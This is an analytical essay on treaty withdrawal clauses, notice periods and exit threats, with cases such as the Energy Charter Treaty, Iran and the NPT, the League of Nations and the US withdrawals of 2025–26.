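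*Populism and Backlashes against International Courts* (2020), by the political scientist Erik Voeten, found that many attacks on these courts follow judgments that fit a populist leader's existing story, for example by protecting an unpopular minority or a rich elite's property. Helfer's research on the Caribbean points to a legal cause. He argued that Trinidad and its neighbours had accepted human rights treaties assuming they could still carry out death sentences, and turned against the treaties when the Privy Council's ruling made this nearly impossible. Both explanations suggest that a ruling's subject and its value in domestic politics matter more than how many cases a government loses.

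Elections and changes of government have reversed more exits than courts have. Gambia revoked its notice after Jammeh lost the presidency, and Hungary revoked its notice after Orbán's defeat. The notice period was essential in Hungary, where the election came ten months after the notice and less than two months before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Peru and Greece also returned after their rulers fell.

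In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held that South Africa's notice of withdrawal from the ICC was unconstitutional and invalid because Parliament had not approved it, and ordered the government to revoke the notice. Its reasoning resembles the British Supreme Court's in *Miller* a month earlier. South Africa's Constitutional Court went further in 2018, holding that the president had acted unlawfully by joining other southern African leaders in closing their regional tribunal to individuals. The leaders had closed it to them after it ruled against Zimbabwe's seizure of white-owned farms.

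Opposition senators challenged Duterte's withdrawal notice in May 2018, but the Philippine Supreme Court decided the case only in March 2021, two years after the exit. It dismissed the case as moot but said the country still had to cooperate with proceedings that had begun before it left. National courts can also promote withdrawal. Venezuela's highest court urged the government in 2008 to leave the American Convention. In 2014 the Dominican Republic's Constitutional Tribunal declared the country's acceptance of the Inter-American Court invalid, weeks after that court condemned the expulsion of people of Haitian descent.

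The next withdrawal notices to take effect are those of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, in June 2027. Soldiers took power in all three countries between 2020 and 2023 and have since cracked down on opponents and the media, so neither an election nor a court is likely to reverse the notices before then.

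## What a right to leave does to commitment

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger joined the International Criminal Court under a statute that let them leave on a year's notice. If a government can cancel its promise this way, its partners have less reason to rely on it. But without a way out, some governments would never make the promise, and others would stay and break it in secret. Research on commitment, meaning how likely a state is to keep a promise once doing so becomes burdensome, supports both points. Researchers disagree mostly about which effect is larger.

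### How an exit right can weaken a promise

If two countries agree to share electricity, one might close some of its own power stations. If the other then withdraws, the first loses the shared supply and no longer has its old one. Helfer reasons that governments that want to cooperate have less reason to spend money on complying if they fear their partners will quit. The first country might instead keep its old stations running as a precaution. It would then gain less from the agreement and lose less by leaving, so the fear of withdrawal would make withdrawal somewhat more likely.

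*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, an economics working paper, reaches a similar result with a formal model. In the model, uncertainty about future domestic policy makes cooperation attractive, but it also means that a government may later back out. Because the amount of cooperation affects the chance of exit, governments start with less cooperation than they would choose if nobody could leave. They never find full cooperation worthwhile, and they don't find it best to remove every possibility of exit.

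The American law professor Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that a constitution should not include a right to secede, even though secession is sometimes morally justified. He saw constitutions as a way for people to bind themselves in advance. He thought that regions that could always secede would compromise less and turn ordinary disputes into disputes about leaving. In 2001 the economists Massimo Bordignon and Sandro Brusco modelled a federation that benefits its members more when they expect it to last. The members may therefore prefer no exit rules, even though this makes any later break-up more expensive.

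These arguments depend on the union usually being worth keeping. Some models in this tradition assume that it always is, which settles the question in advance. Bordignon and Brusco allow for changes that make a break-up better, but their members start out identical, so their model excludes a small, poor state that joins a rich bloc expecting to be outvoted.

A ban on leaving also works only if it can be enforced. A federation has an army and police, and the United States used its army to stop the southern states from leaving in the 1860s. Treaty members can rarely force each other to stay, so the lack of a withdrawal clause does less to keep them in. Indonesia, for example, left the United Nations even though the UN Charter has no such clause. Even in a federation, a ban may only replace a lawful exit with a violent one. Montenegro left its union with Serbia peacefully in 2006, under a constitution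 that allowed either member to leave after three years.

### How it can strengthen cooperation

Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. A government joining a treaty does not know how burdensome it will be in ten years or who will then be in power. A lawful way out limits that risk, so more governments are willing to join, and they may accept stricter duties. Helfer also thinks exit terms help select members, because strict terms deter governments that are not serious about complying. Lenient terms let a member leave when circumstances change instead of staying and habitually violating the treaty.

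Helfer claims that states will promise more when a treaty lets them leave. In the working paper they promise less, but the comparison is different. The paper compares a world where governments can back out with one where they cannot. Helfer compares treaties that permit exit with treaties that forbid it, and a determined government can abandon either kind. The effect of a clause therefore depends on how much it changes the chance of departure. If governments would leave anyway, the clause does little harm and may attract members. But the loss of trust may outweigh that gain if the clause makes leaving much easier.

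Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, examine how large the penalty for using such a way out should be. Their model concerns temporary escape clauses, not withdrawal. Two identical countries bargain over the penalty, then set their trade barriers over many periods. Domestic firms sometimes press harder for protection, and neither government can predict when. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure breaks the agreement and its partner retaliates. With an escape clause, the government raises its barriers for a period, accepts the penalty and then returns to cooperation.

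Rosendorff and Milner find that a moderate penalty for using an escape clause makes cooperation deeper and more durable. It also makes the agreement easier to reach, because governments bargain less stubbornly over terms they can later adjust. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they break the agreement in bad times, just as they would without the clause.

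Only part of this result applies to withdrawal. A government that accepts the penalty signals that it intends to comply again, whereas a state that withdraws makes no promise to return. The lesson that exit should carry a moderate penalty applies better, though trade practice did not follow the theory closely. According to Helfer, members of GATT, the world trade agreement of 1947, used its main escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Compensation and retaliation, which were supposed to penalize use of the clause, came to play only a trivial part.

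A right to leave can also make powerful members' promises more believable. Daßler and colleagues model an organisation in which a dominant bloc can outvote the other members and adopt policies that benefit itself at their expense. If the weaker states cannot leave, the bloc may take more from them than they gained by joining, and they can foresee this and refuse to join. A right to leave forces the bloc to limit what it takes if it wants to keep them. According to Huysmans, the eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 had similar fears.

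No state leaves in this model, so a clause that no state has used may still restrain the majority. It does so only if the bloc wants the weaker states to stay. Daßler and colleagues also accept that exit clauses can undermine organisations whose benefits reach everyone, such as the International Monetary Fund, which supports global financial stability, because a country that leaves keeps some of the benefit and stops contributing.

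The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that the conditions attached to an exit right matter more than the right itself. Her chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) argues that details such as notice periods let treaties adapt to surprises while preventing members from exploiting that freedom. In her random sample of treaties, 70 per cent had a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent an escape clause. Only 13 treaties, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or limited duration. The opening chapter of the same book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that over 80 per cent of the economic agreements had an end date. These figures show that governments value flexibility, but not whether it makes them cooperate more. Koremenos also assumes that negotiators choose clauses rationally to suit the problem they face.

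### What a notice period changes

A notice period can discourage withdrawal by delaying the leaver's gain or by giving the other members time to respond. In a simple model, these two effects are quite different.

Suppose a state would gain *G* by being the first to do something the treaty forbids, such as building a new weapon, and would lose cooperation worth *L*. It must give *n* months' notice, and it values a benefit one month away at 98 per cent of the same benefit today. Leaving pays if

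0.98ⁿ × *G* > *L*

If *G* is 100, the gain is worth about 94 with three months' notice and 78 with twelve. Extending the notice period from three months to twelve changes the state's decision only if *L* lies between those two numbers. If *L* is 50, the notice period would have to reach 35 months for delay alone to keep the state in.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of delay. A government with a monthly discount factor of 0.98 is impatient, since it discounts a benefit a year away by more than a fifth. With a factor of 0.995, the gain would still be worth 94 after twelve months. The formula also assumes that the leaver loses the benefits of cooperation as soon as it gives notice. If cooperation continues until the exit takes effect, the delay postpones the state's loss as well as its gain, so it does not deter exit.

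The time the other members need to catch up or protect themselves, their response time, matters more. Suppose it is twelve months, and let *G* be the value of a full head start of that length. If they start work on the day they receive the notice, each month of notice shortens the leaver's head start by a month.

| Notice period | Gain of 100, reduced only by delay | Head start left | Gain after delay and response |
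|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12 months | 100 |
| 3 months | 94 | 9 months | 71 |
| 6 months | 89 | 6 months | 44 |
| 12 months | 78 | None | 0 |

If the lost cooperation is worth 50, six months' notice is now enough to keep the state from withdrawing. The state gains no head start once the notice period is at least as long as the response time.

This result holds only if the others start responding at once and the leaver waits. If the others spend four months arguing over a response, the notice period must be four months longer to have the same effect. If the leaver secretly begins work during the notice period, it recovers part of its head start. North Korea's notice period in 2003 achieved little because the Security Council was divided and the inspectors were gone.

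### Open exit or secret breach

A state can also stay in the treaty and cheat. Helfer asks why any government would leave publicly if it could cheat secretly with little risk of discovery, and the same numbers suggest an answer.

Suppose cheating gives a state the full head start, worth 100, at once. If the others find out, it loses cooperation worth 50 and suffers a penalty of another 50. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worth 50 on average. Leaving openly on three months' notice reduces the head start to 71, and subtracting the lost cooperation leaves 21. The state will prefer open exit only if the chance of detection is above about 79 per cent.

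With twelve months' notice, the state would lose 50 by leaving openly and gain nothing, so it would stay. But it would still cheat unless detection was certain. Raising the penalty from 50 to 100 would deter cheating once the chance of detection reached two in three. Strict exit terms therefore work best alongside inspections and penalties. Without these, strict terms may lead states to cheat secretly instead of leaving openly, which gives the other members no warning.

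Helfer expects a state that follows the exit procedure and explains its decision to suffer little damage to its reputation, provided it regularly takes part in other treaties. But leaving a major organisation, or abandoning a broad set of obligations, may do more damage than breaking a single promise, so a government that cares about its reputation might prefer a small breach to an open exit.

### Evidence from treaty design

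Negotiators seem to think along these lines, since Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods where members are tempted to cheat and longer initial periods where a government may go back on its word. Their study covers 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, according to Peacock and colleagues. That is a small sample to divide among different problems and subjects. The patterns are evidence of what negotiators wanted, but they don't show whether the longer periods kept anyone in a treaty.

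Huikuri and Shim studied over 2,500 investment treaties. They argue that a country whose firms invest abroad wants to bind the government that receives the investment, but the same terms bind its own government. This is a bigger problem for democracies because a new government may want to change policy. Australia's plain cigarette packaging and Germany's nuclear phase-out, for example, both led to costly claims by investors. Huikuri and Shim therefore expected democracies to accept long commitments mainly when their partner was an autocracy and seemed more likely to seize property.

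The results support this. For the most democratic investing countries, the estimates imply that a treaty with the most autocratic partner binds both sides for about 2.7 years longer than one with the most democratic partner. The estimates show no clear difference for autocratic investing countries. Each earlier investor claim against either country was associated with a commitment about three months shorter.

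Huikuri and Shim control for many features of the countries and treaties, and for the fact that only some pairs of countries sign a treaty. But their main estimate uses only 1,287 treaties, and they assume that the country with the larger economy is the main investor. Unmeasured differences between partners could also explain part of the result. They also found that treaties that leave governments less room to regulate tend to bind them for longer. This fits poorly with Helfer's prediction that easier exit encourages stricter promises. Powerful investing countries may have obtained both strict duties and long commitments.

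Peacock and colleagues also tested whether the length of the notice period affects governments' willingness to sign environmental treaties, using decisions from 2004 to 2014. Compared with treaties requiring exactly twelve months' notice, the odds of a state signing were about ten times higher if the notice period was longer and about one-sixth as high if it was shorter. Governments in this sample did not seem to prefer the quickest way out, perhaps because they valued protection against sudden departures by others.

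The tenfold figure is fragile, however, because only about a dozen of the treaties required more than twelve months' notice, and a few popular treaties could produce a large effect in so small a group. From 1994 to 2004, treaties with these long notice periods were less likely to attract signatures. Flexibility for states that remain members had a less surprising effect. Each step up a four-level scale, which covered reservations, exceptions and later amendments, roughly doubled the odds of signing.

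None of these studies assigned exit terms at random. Negotiators choose the terms with likely members and problems in mind, so a treaty that everyone expects to succeed may have both strict terms and many signatures. The studies provide good evidence that negotiators choose withdrawal clauses deliberately rather than copying standard text, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular clause causes states to join or keep their promises.

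### The Energy Charter Treaty's 20-year rule

Investors need much longer than governments to respond when a state leaves a treaty. A company that has built a pipeline or power station cannot move it during a year's notice, and may need decades to recover its money. This helps explain why obligations in investment treaties last so long after a state withdraws. If protection continues for 20 years, a company can rely on it when deciding whether to build.

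Governments signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, largely to encourage western investment in the energy industries of the former Soviet bloc. The treaty lets foreign investors seek compensation from governments through international arbitration. A member can leave on one year's notice, but the treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after the withdrawal takes effect.

Italy left the treaty on 1 January 2016. The following year Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim because Italy had refused it permission to produce oil in the Adriatic. In 2022 arbitrators awarded it about €190 million. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because one arbitrator had failed to disclose relevant information, not because Italy had left.

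Other European governments increasingly saw the treaty as an obstacle to climate policy, since it protected fossil fuel investments too. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, Britain in April 2025 and the EU in June 2025. Existing foreign investments in Germany keep their protection until December 2043. The 20-year rule did not prevent these departures, but it delayed much of their effect.

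The rule also made leaving less attractive than reform in one respect, because existing fossil fuel investments in the EU would stay protected for longer. The European Commission had first supported a revised treaty that would have ended that protection after about ten years. Several member states refused to back it, and in 2023 the Commission proposed that the whole EU leave.

EU members have tried to shorten that period among themselves. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that investors from one member state could not use the treaty's arbitration procedure against another. In June 2024 the EU and 26 of its 27 members declared that the ruling also applied during the 20 years after withdrawal. Arbitrators have mostly rejected the EU's position. That position also does not affect claims by investors from countries outside the EU, such as Japan and Switzerland, because governments can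 agree among themselves to give up the treaty's protection only for their own investors.

Obligations that long outlast a treaty may not discourage the states that investors trust most from leaving. Wu (2024) examined 473 investment treaties involving 112 countries over 50 years. Countries that ranked higher on performance indicators were more likely to end a treaty unilaterally when its surviving obligations posed a longer-term threat to investment relations with the other country. Wu suggests that a better reputation lets a country use such an exit to gain bargaining leverage. A simpler explanation could be that a country that already attracts investors has less need of a treaty to reassure them.

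## Threats to leave, actual exits and their consequences

A right to leave can change how an organisation treats a member that never uses it. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, organisation or state gets worse, people can exit, by buying elsewhere or resigning, or use voice, by complaining and pressing for change. Managers take complaints more seriously when the people complaining might leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because those who care most about quality often leave first. Hirschman gave the example of the Nigerian railways, where dissatisfied customers switched to lorries instead of pressing for better trains. Losing them had little effect on the railway because it had public money behind it.

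Most treaties make states wait before leaving, unlike railway customers, who can leave at once. Daßler and colleagues point out that a weak state can give notice and then use the notice period to renegotiate its membership. It still has a seat and a vote during that time, so it can use exit and voice together.

### When a threat becomes blackmail

If membership is worth 40 to a state and leaving is worth 50, its threat to leave is credible, and a concession worth 10 would be enough to keep it. If the other members would lose 60 from its exit, and would lose as much from a concession as the state gains, they would be better off conceding anything less than 60 than letting it leave, so the state can demand far more than 10.

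A demand near 10 corrects the terms of a membership that has become a bad deal. A demand near 60 makes the other members give in to avoid the harm the exit would cause them. The European Commission feared this in 2003, when one of its officials warned of "blackmail". If membership were worth 55 to the state, the threat would be a bluff, but the other members don't know these numbers and may meet the demand anyway.

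Powerful states are best placed to use the threat of leaving as blackmail because their departure usually does the most harm. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* proposes special exit penalties for them, along with privileges such as veto rights to keep them interested in membership. A penalty would make leaving less attractive and the threat less credible. But a state powerful enough to need such a penalty may also be powerful enough to refuse to join on those terms, or to leave and ignore the penalty.

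### Which threats succeed and which states leave

States carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave international organisations, according to a calculation cited in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most threats as a late bargaining move, which governments make after votes, money and ordinary diplomacy have failed.

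Threats to leave have succeeded most clearly at the Universal Postal Union, which sets what postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail. The United States complained that the rates made it too cheap to send small parcels from China. It gave a year's notice in October 2018, the members agreed in September 2019 to let it raise its charges, and it withdrew its notice. The demand was narrow, the other members needed access to American addresses, and the notice period set a deadline.

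The evidence on NATO is weaker. President Trump threatened to leave the alliance in 2018, and other members then moved faster towards spending 2 per cent of national income on defence. But they had set that target in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, and their spending was already rising.

A government may drop a threat because it won a concession, because it was bluffing, or because it lost an election, so the figure of 90 per cent does not measure how often threats work. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also warn that others will stop believing a state that threatens to leave too often.

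One study of actual departures counted 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The states that left tended to have policy preferences far from those of the other members, and many were losing power relative to them. A declining state has a reason to act early, since its bargaining position will be worse later, while a rising state can wait. The study found no general link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, and no upward trend in withdrawals. As Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* explains, the count leaves out agreements without a permanent secretariat of their own, including the New START arms treaty and the Paris Agreement.

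*Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations* covers more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations and links them partly to members' inability to exert influence or to prevail under majority rule. A companion study, *Between Crisis and Revival*, found that when such organisations changed after a threat or an exit, they often became stronger. The threatening state may still not have got what it wanted, because the other members may have strengthened rules it disliked.

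### Iran's threats to leave the NPT

For years Iran has threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has not given notice. In January 2020 its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said Iran would leave if European governments sent its nuclear case back to the UN Security Council. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the process that restored UN sanctions the following month, but Iran stayed in the treaty.

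By then Iran had a much stronger reason to leave the treaty. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026 with joint Israeli and American attacks on Tehran and other cities, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). The two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, but the 60 days it allowed for negotiating a final agreement ran out in August. In October Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) still described the United States as waging war on Iran.

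In September an Iranian member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, submitted an urgent bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, disagreed. *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (فيتو, 2026) reports him as saying that higher officials had ruled out leaving and that even debating it in parliament could harm the country further. In his view, Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon.

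His objection follows from the notice period. A state that announces its withdrawal before it has a bomb gives its enemies three months' warning and a reason to attack. Other members need that time to protect themselves, but they can also use it to strike, and Iran has recently been attacked.

Iran would also lose diplomatic support by leaving. Мельникова (2026), in the *Izvestia* article *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, reported that neither Russia nor China backed withdrawal. Iran would also lose its claim under the treaty to peaceful nuclear technology. It already had part of what it would gain by leaving, since a law of July 2025 suspended cooperation with the IAEA while Iran remained in the treaty.

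Iran still benefits from leaving open whether it will withdraw. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the decision would depend on American behaviour. Xinhua also reports his conditions for ending the war, which included the release of frozen Iranian money and the lifting of a naval blockade. Members of the treaty other than the United States cannot grant these. Iran is using its membership of a nearly universal treaty to bargain with the United States, as North Korea did in 1993.

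If Iran gave notice, attacks on its nuclear sites would fit the wording of Article X better than the military exercise North Korea cited in 1993, because they are specific events that have already happened and concern nuclear facilities. Other governments could reply that Iran's own breaches helped cause the crisis, but the clause leaves the judgement to the departing state.

Calls for Iran to leave the NPT grew in November 2026. They now also came from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the country's supreme leader, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran's NPT exit debate*, 2026). On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that Iran had made no decision, according to the Russian state outlet RT (*МИД Ирана*, 2026). The same day the lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi said that exit bills were registered in parliament and that deputies were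 willing to pass them (Церковный, *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, 2026). In early December Iran was still a party and had not given notice of withdrawal.

### What leaving costs the state that leaves

States rarely leave treaties unilaterally. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and only 572 cases in which one state left while the others remained bound, fewer than one for every hundred ratifications.

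Schmidt then tested whether other countries became less willing to join treaties alongside a state that had left one. He used a difference-in-differences design, which compared changes over the same period between countries that belonged to the treaty the state had left and countries that did not. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, since countries might have been joining fewer treaties anyway.

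He illustrates the method with seven imaginary states, one of which leaves a treaty it shares with two others. Before the exit, those two join an average of 1.5 treaties to which the leaver belongs, counting the one it later leaves. Afterwards they join an average of 0.5, a fall of 1. The average for the four states outside the treaty falls from 1 to 0.5 over the same period. The estimated effect of the exit is the extra fall of 0.5 among the two remaining members.

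To estimate the effect of exits, Schmidt used the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, because later leavers might have been following the first. He matched each remaining member with non-members that had similar histories over the previous four years, including their trade and treaty-making with the leaver. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the leaver than the matched non-members did. For an average treaty with 25 members, that means 339 ratifications instead of 368, or about one fewer per member. Exits by major powers had larger effects.

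The design assumes that both groups would have followed the same path if the state had stayed. Their similar records before the exit support this assumption but cannot prove it. A new government might leave a treaty and, in the same year, adopt other policies that offend the same countries. The estimate would then include their reaction to those policies. Schmidt's records omit states that quietly stopped complying, so the study cannot show whether states suffer more for leaving openly than for breaching a treaty in secret. Counting ratifications also gives a minor commodity agreement the same weight as a major arms treaty.

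His case study of France is a check on the average. In 1966 President de Gaulle pulled France out of an agreement on allied troops, and President Johnson told American officials to avoid recriminations. Senior American and West German officials still pushed for harder terms in the talks that followed. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for several years, but the number had returned to its earlier level by 1972, soon after de Gaulle's death.

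*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that investors see more political risk in countries that leave international organisations, and that these countries are less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council. Leaving economic organisations caused only limited material losses, partly because governments tend to leave when they expect to lose little. Britain's losses after Brexit were therefore unusual, and the union it left was unusually deep.

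### Whether exits spread and organisations collapse

Most withdrawals do not lead to others, but the departure of a powerful state makes further exits more likely. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries, has experienced both outcomes. The United States, which had paid a quarter of the budget, left in 1996. UNIDO cut staff and reorganised, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. Britain announced its exit in 2012, and eight countries followed over the next five years, including France, Belgium and Denmark. The timing alone is not enough to tell whether they were copying Britain or shared its doubts about whether the organisation was worth the money.

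Exits rarely kill an organisation. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) finds that 136 of 532 organisations died between 1909 and 2014, and that only 7 per cent of those deaths came after a withdrawal. Neither a single exit nor several at once clearly raised the risk of death.

The published estimate implies that an organisation was about five times as likely to die in the year after a founding member left. But the data include only 74 withdrawals by founders, and fewer than 1 per cent of organisations die in a normal year, so this result must rest on a handful of deaths. The margin of error runs from about 1.4 to almost 20 times. The founders may also have left because the organisation was already failing. Brazil and the United States dropped out of the International Tin Council in 1982, when new technology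 had reduced demand for tin, and the council could not have held prices up for long even with them.

The same article reports that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left, but this finding deserves more caution. The estimate puts the risk of death in the year after such an exit at practically zero, which happens when no organisation in the data died in that year. With about 100 such exits and a normal death rate of 0.7 per cent, one would expect fewer than one death anyway. Some organisations do reform after a powerful member leaves, as UNIDO did, but the estimate is weak evidence that such exits generally help.

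### The League of Nations

The League of Nations had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in April 1946. Its worst losses followed its failure to stop aggression by its own members. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, and the League took until February 1933 to adopt a report rejecting the puppet state Japan had set up there. Japan gave notice the next month. Germany announced its exit that October, when it also walked out of the world disarmament conference. Italy followed in December 1937, after the League had imposed and then lifted sanctions on it for invading Ethiopia.

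This order of events suggests that the exits were mainly a symptom of the League's weakness. Japan already held Manchuria when it gave notice, and Italy had already conquered Ethiopia. A League without a withdrawal clause would have had the same trouble forcing Japan out of Manchuria or Italy out of Ethiopia. The League had also started without two of the strongest powers, as the United States never joined and the Soviet Union joined only in 1934.

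The departures still weakened the League further, because members had promised to help one another against attack, and that promise lost value each time a strong state left. Several Latin American countries withdrew in the late 1930s, when membership still cost money but offered little protection. Exit can therefore start as a result of an organisation's weakness and then add to it, especially when the organisation's benefits depend on who belongs to it.

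### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

Japan's exit from naval arms control had a more direct effect because it ended the treaty for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to the United States and Britain each. The treaty was to last at least until the end of 1936, and its exit clause gave each party a right to terminate it for all five with two years' notice, rather than a right to withdraw alone.

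In talks in 1934, Japan asked Britain and the United States for naval equality. They refused, and on 29 December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty required the five powers to meet within a year of such a notice, which gave them a last chance to bargain. They met in London in December 1935, but Japan left the conference in January after again failing to win equality. The treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the size the treaty had allowed.

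Japan's notice partly reflected its navy's long resentment of the ratio and the damage that the occupation of Manchuria had already done to relations. But the limits had restrained all five fleets, and their removal allowed construction that would otherwise have been a visible breach. The two years' notice gave the other powers time to prepare, but it also let Japan design ships that it could not yet lawfully build. In terms of the earlier model, the notice period therefore shortened Japan's head start by less than two years.

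A clause that released only Japan would have kept the treaty formally in force, but the other powers would hardly have accepted limits on their own fleets while Japan built freely. Although Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936, it limited the size of ships and guns instead of the total size of each fleet, and it let them exceed those limits if an outside power did.

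### The landmine ban

Five countries that border Russia or its ally Belarus left the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had given the required six months' notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security situation.

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended leaving the mine ban in March 2025, so these governments coordinated their decision. This differs from contagion in which one exit surprises others into following. They also faced the same threat from Russia, which had never joined the ban and was using mines on a large scale. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the threat did not make leaving inevitable, though Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's.

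Under the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, a state that is at war when its six-month withdrawal period ends remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when governments are most tempted to use mines. Ukraine could not leave in time to use mines lawfully against Russia, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention. The convention does not provide for suspension, and other parties disputed that it was allowed. Ukraine's neighbours could therefore withdraw to prepare for a possible invasion, but Ukraine could not withdraw while it was fighting one.

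The Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines still has more than 160 parties, so it has not collapsed. But the exits weakened the idea that these mines are unacceptable in any circumstances, and that idea was the main restraint on states that had never joined.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. In February he ordered a review of all US memberships. On 7 January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 more bodies, about half of them linked to the UN.

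Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that this number is easy to misread. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of these are on the list, among them the International Tropical Timber Organization. Many of the other entries are forums, funds or programmes. A few, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. It is mostly leaving bodies in which it has less control, while keeping its seat in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes, and in the UN, where it has a veto.

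The lost funding matters more than the number of bodies the United States leaves. IDDRI's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations* (2026) reports that the country supplied 20 per cent of the WHO's budget in 2022 and 2023, and that its exit could leave the UN's climate secretariat about 22 per cent short. These exits are a cause of decline because the bodies must cut programmes, but they are also a symptom of American dissatisfaction that had already led to late payments and blocked appointments elsewhere.

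Some countries have followed the United States in announcing withdrawals. Argentina announced that it would leave the WHO about two weeks after the American order, and cited similar complaints. Chad announced in July 2026 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. Its foreign minister said that days earlier an American official had asked the country to reconsider its membership, which looks more like recruitment than imitation. Most WHO members stayed, however, and in May 2025 they adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that this might have been impossible had the United States taken part, though its absence also leaves the agreement with less money and expertise.

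Past American exits were often temporary. The United States later rejoined six of the 12 organisations it left between 1919 and 2011, and none of the 12 ceased to exist. For all countries, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the share of withdrawals followed by a return at 40 per cent in their 2024 article and at about half in their 2026 brief. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, twice and returned both times. Its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

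## What a right to leave does to correctability

Correctability is the degree to which people can change or end an arrangement once they see that it is mistaken. A withdrawal clause directly provides one form of it, by letting a single member free itself, but it doesn't directly help the members change the arrangement together. When the United States leaves UNESCO at the end of 2026, for example, it will free itself from an organisation it dislikes, but UNESCO will carry on as before unless the remaining members agree to change it.

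Helfer divides the tools that make treaties flexible in much the same way. Tools that a state uses alone, such as withdrawal or a reservation, usually reduce the risk only for that state, while tools that members use together, such as amendment or an expiry date, generally reduce it for everyone. Negotiators can use more of one kind and less of the other, since a treaty that expires soon or is easy to leave has less need for other safeguards.

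Exit can also bring about collective change. In the mid-1990s the United States and the European Communities withdrew from GATT, the earlier world trade agreement, and joined the new World Trade Organization, whose rules came as a single package. Developing countries had to accept all of it or lose the trade terms they had with the two largest markets. This updated the rules for nearly everyone, but only because the other members could not do without the states that left.

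### What happens when members disagree

| Tool | Whose agreement it needs | Result if members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The departing state's | The state leaves and the treaty continues |
| Amendment | All members or a large majority, usually with ratification | The treaty stays as it is |
| Review conference | Often everyone's | The treaty stays as it is |
| Expiry date | The members', to renew the treaty | The treaty ends |
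| Adjustable limits | A set majority's | The limits stay as they are |

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have used several of these tools. Article X(2) required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide by majority whether it would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". According to Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, many states without nuclear weapons were disappointed by the slow pace of disarmament and feared that a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals forever without having to answer for it.

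Indonesia and South Africa proposed a bargain, which the conference adopted without a vote in May 1995. The treaty became permanent, and in return its members strengthened the reviews they held every five years and agreed on a list of aims. A Canadian ambassador called the goal "permanence with accountability". The aims, as given in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, include a nuclear test ban by 1996, early negotiations to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. A separate resolution supported a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

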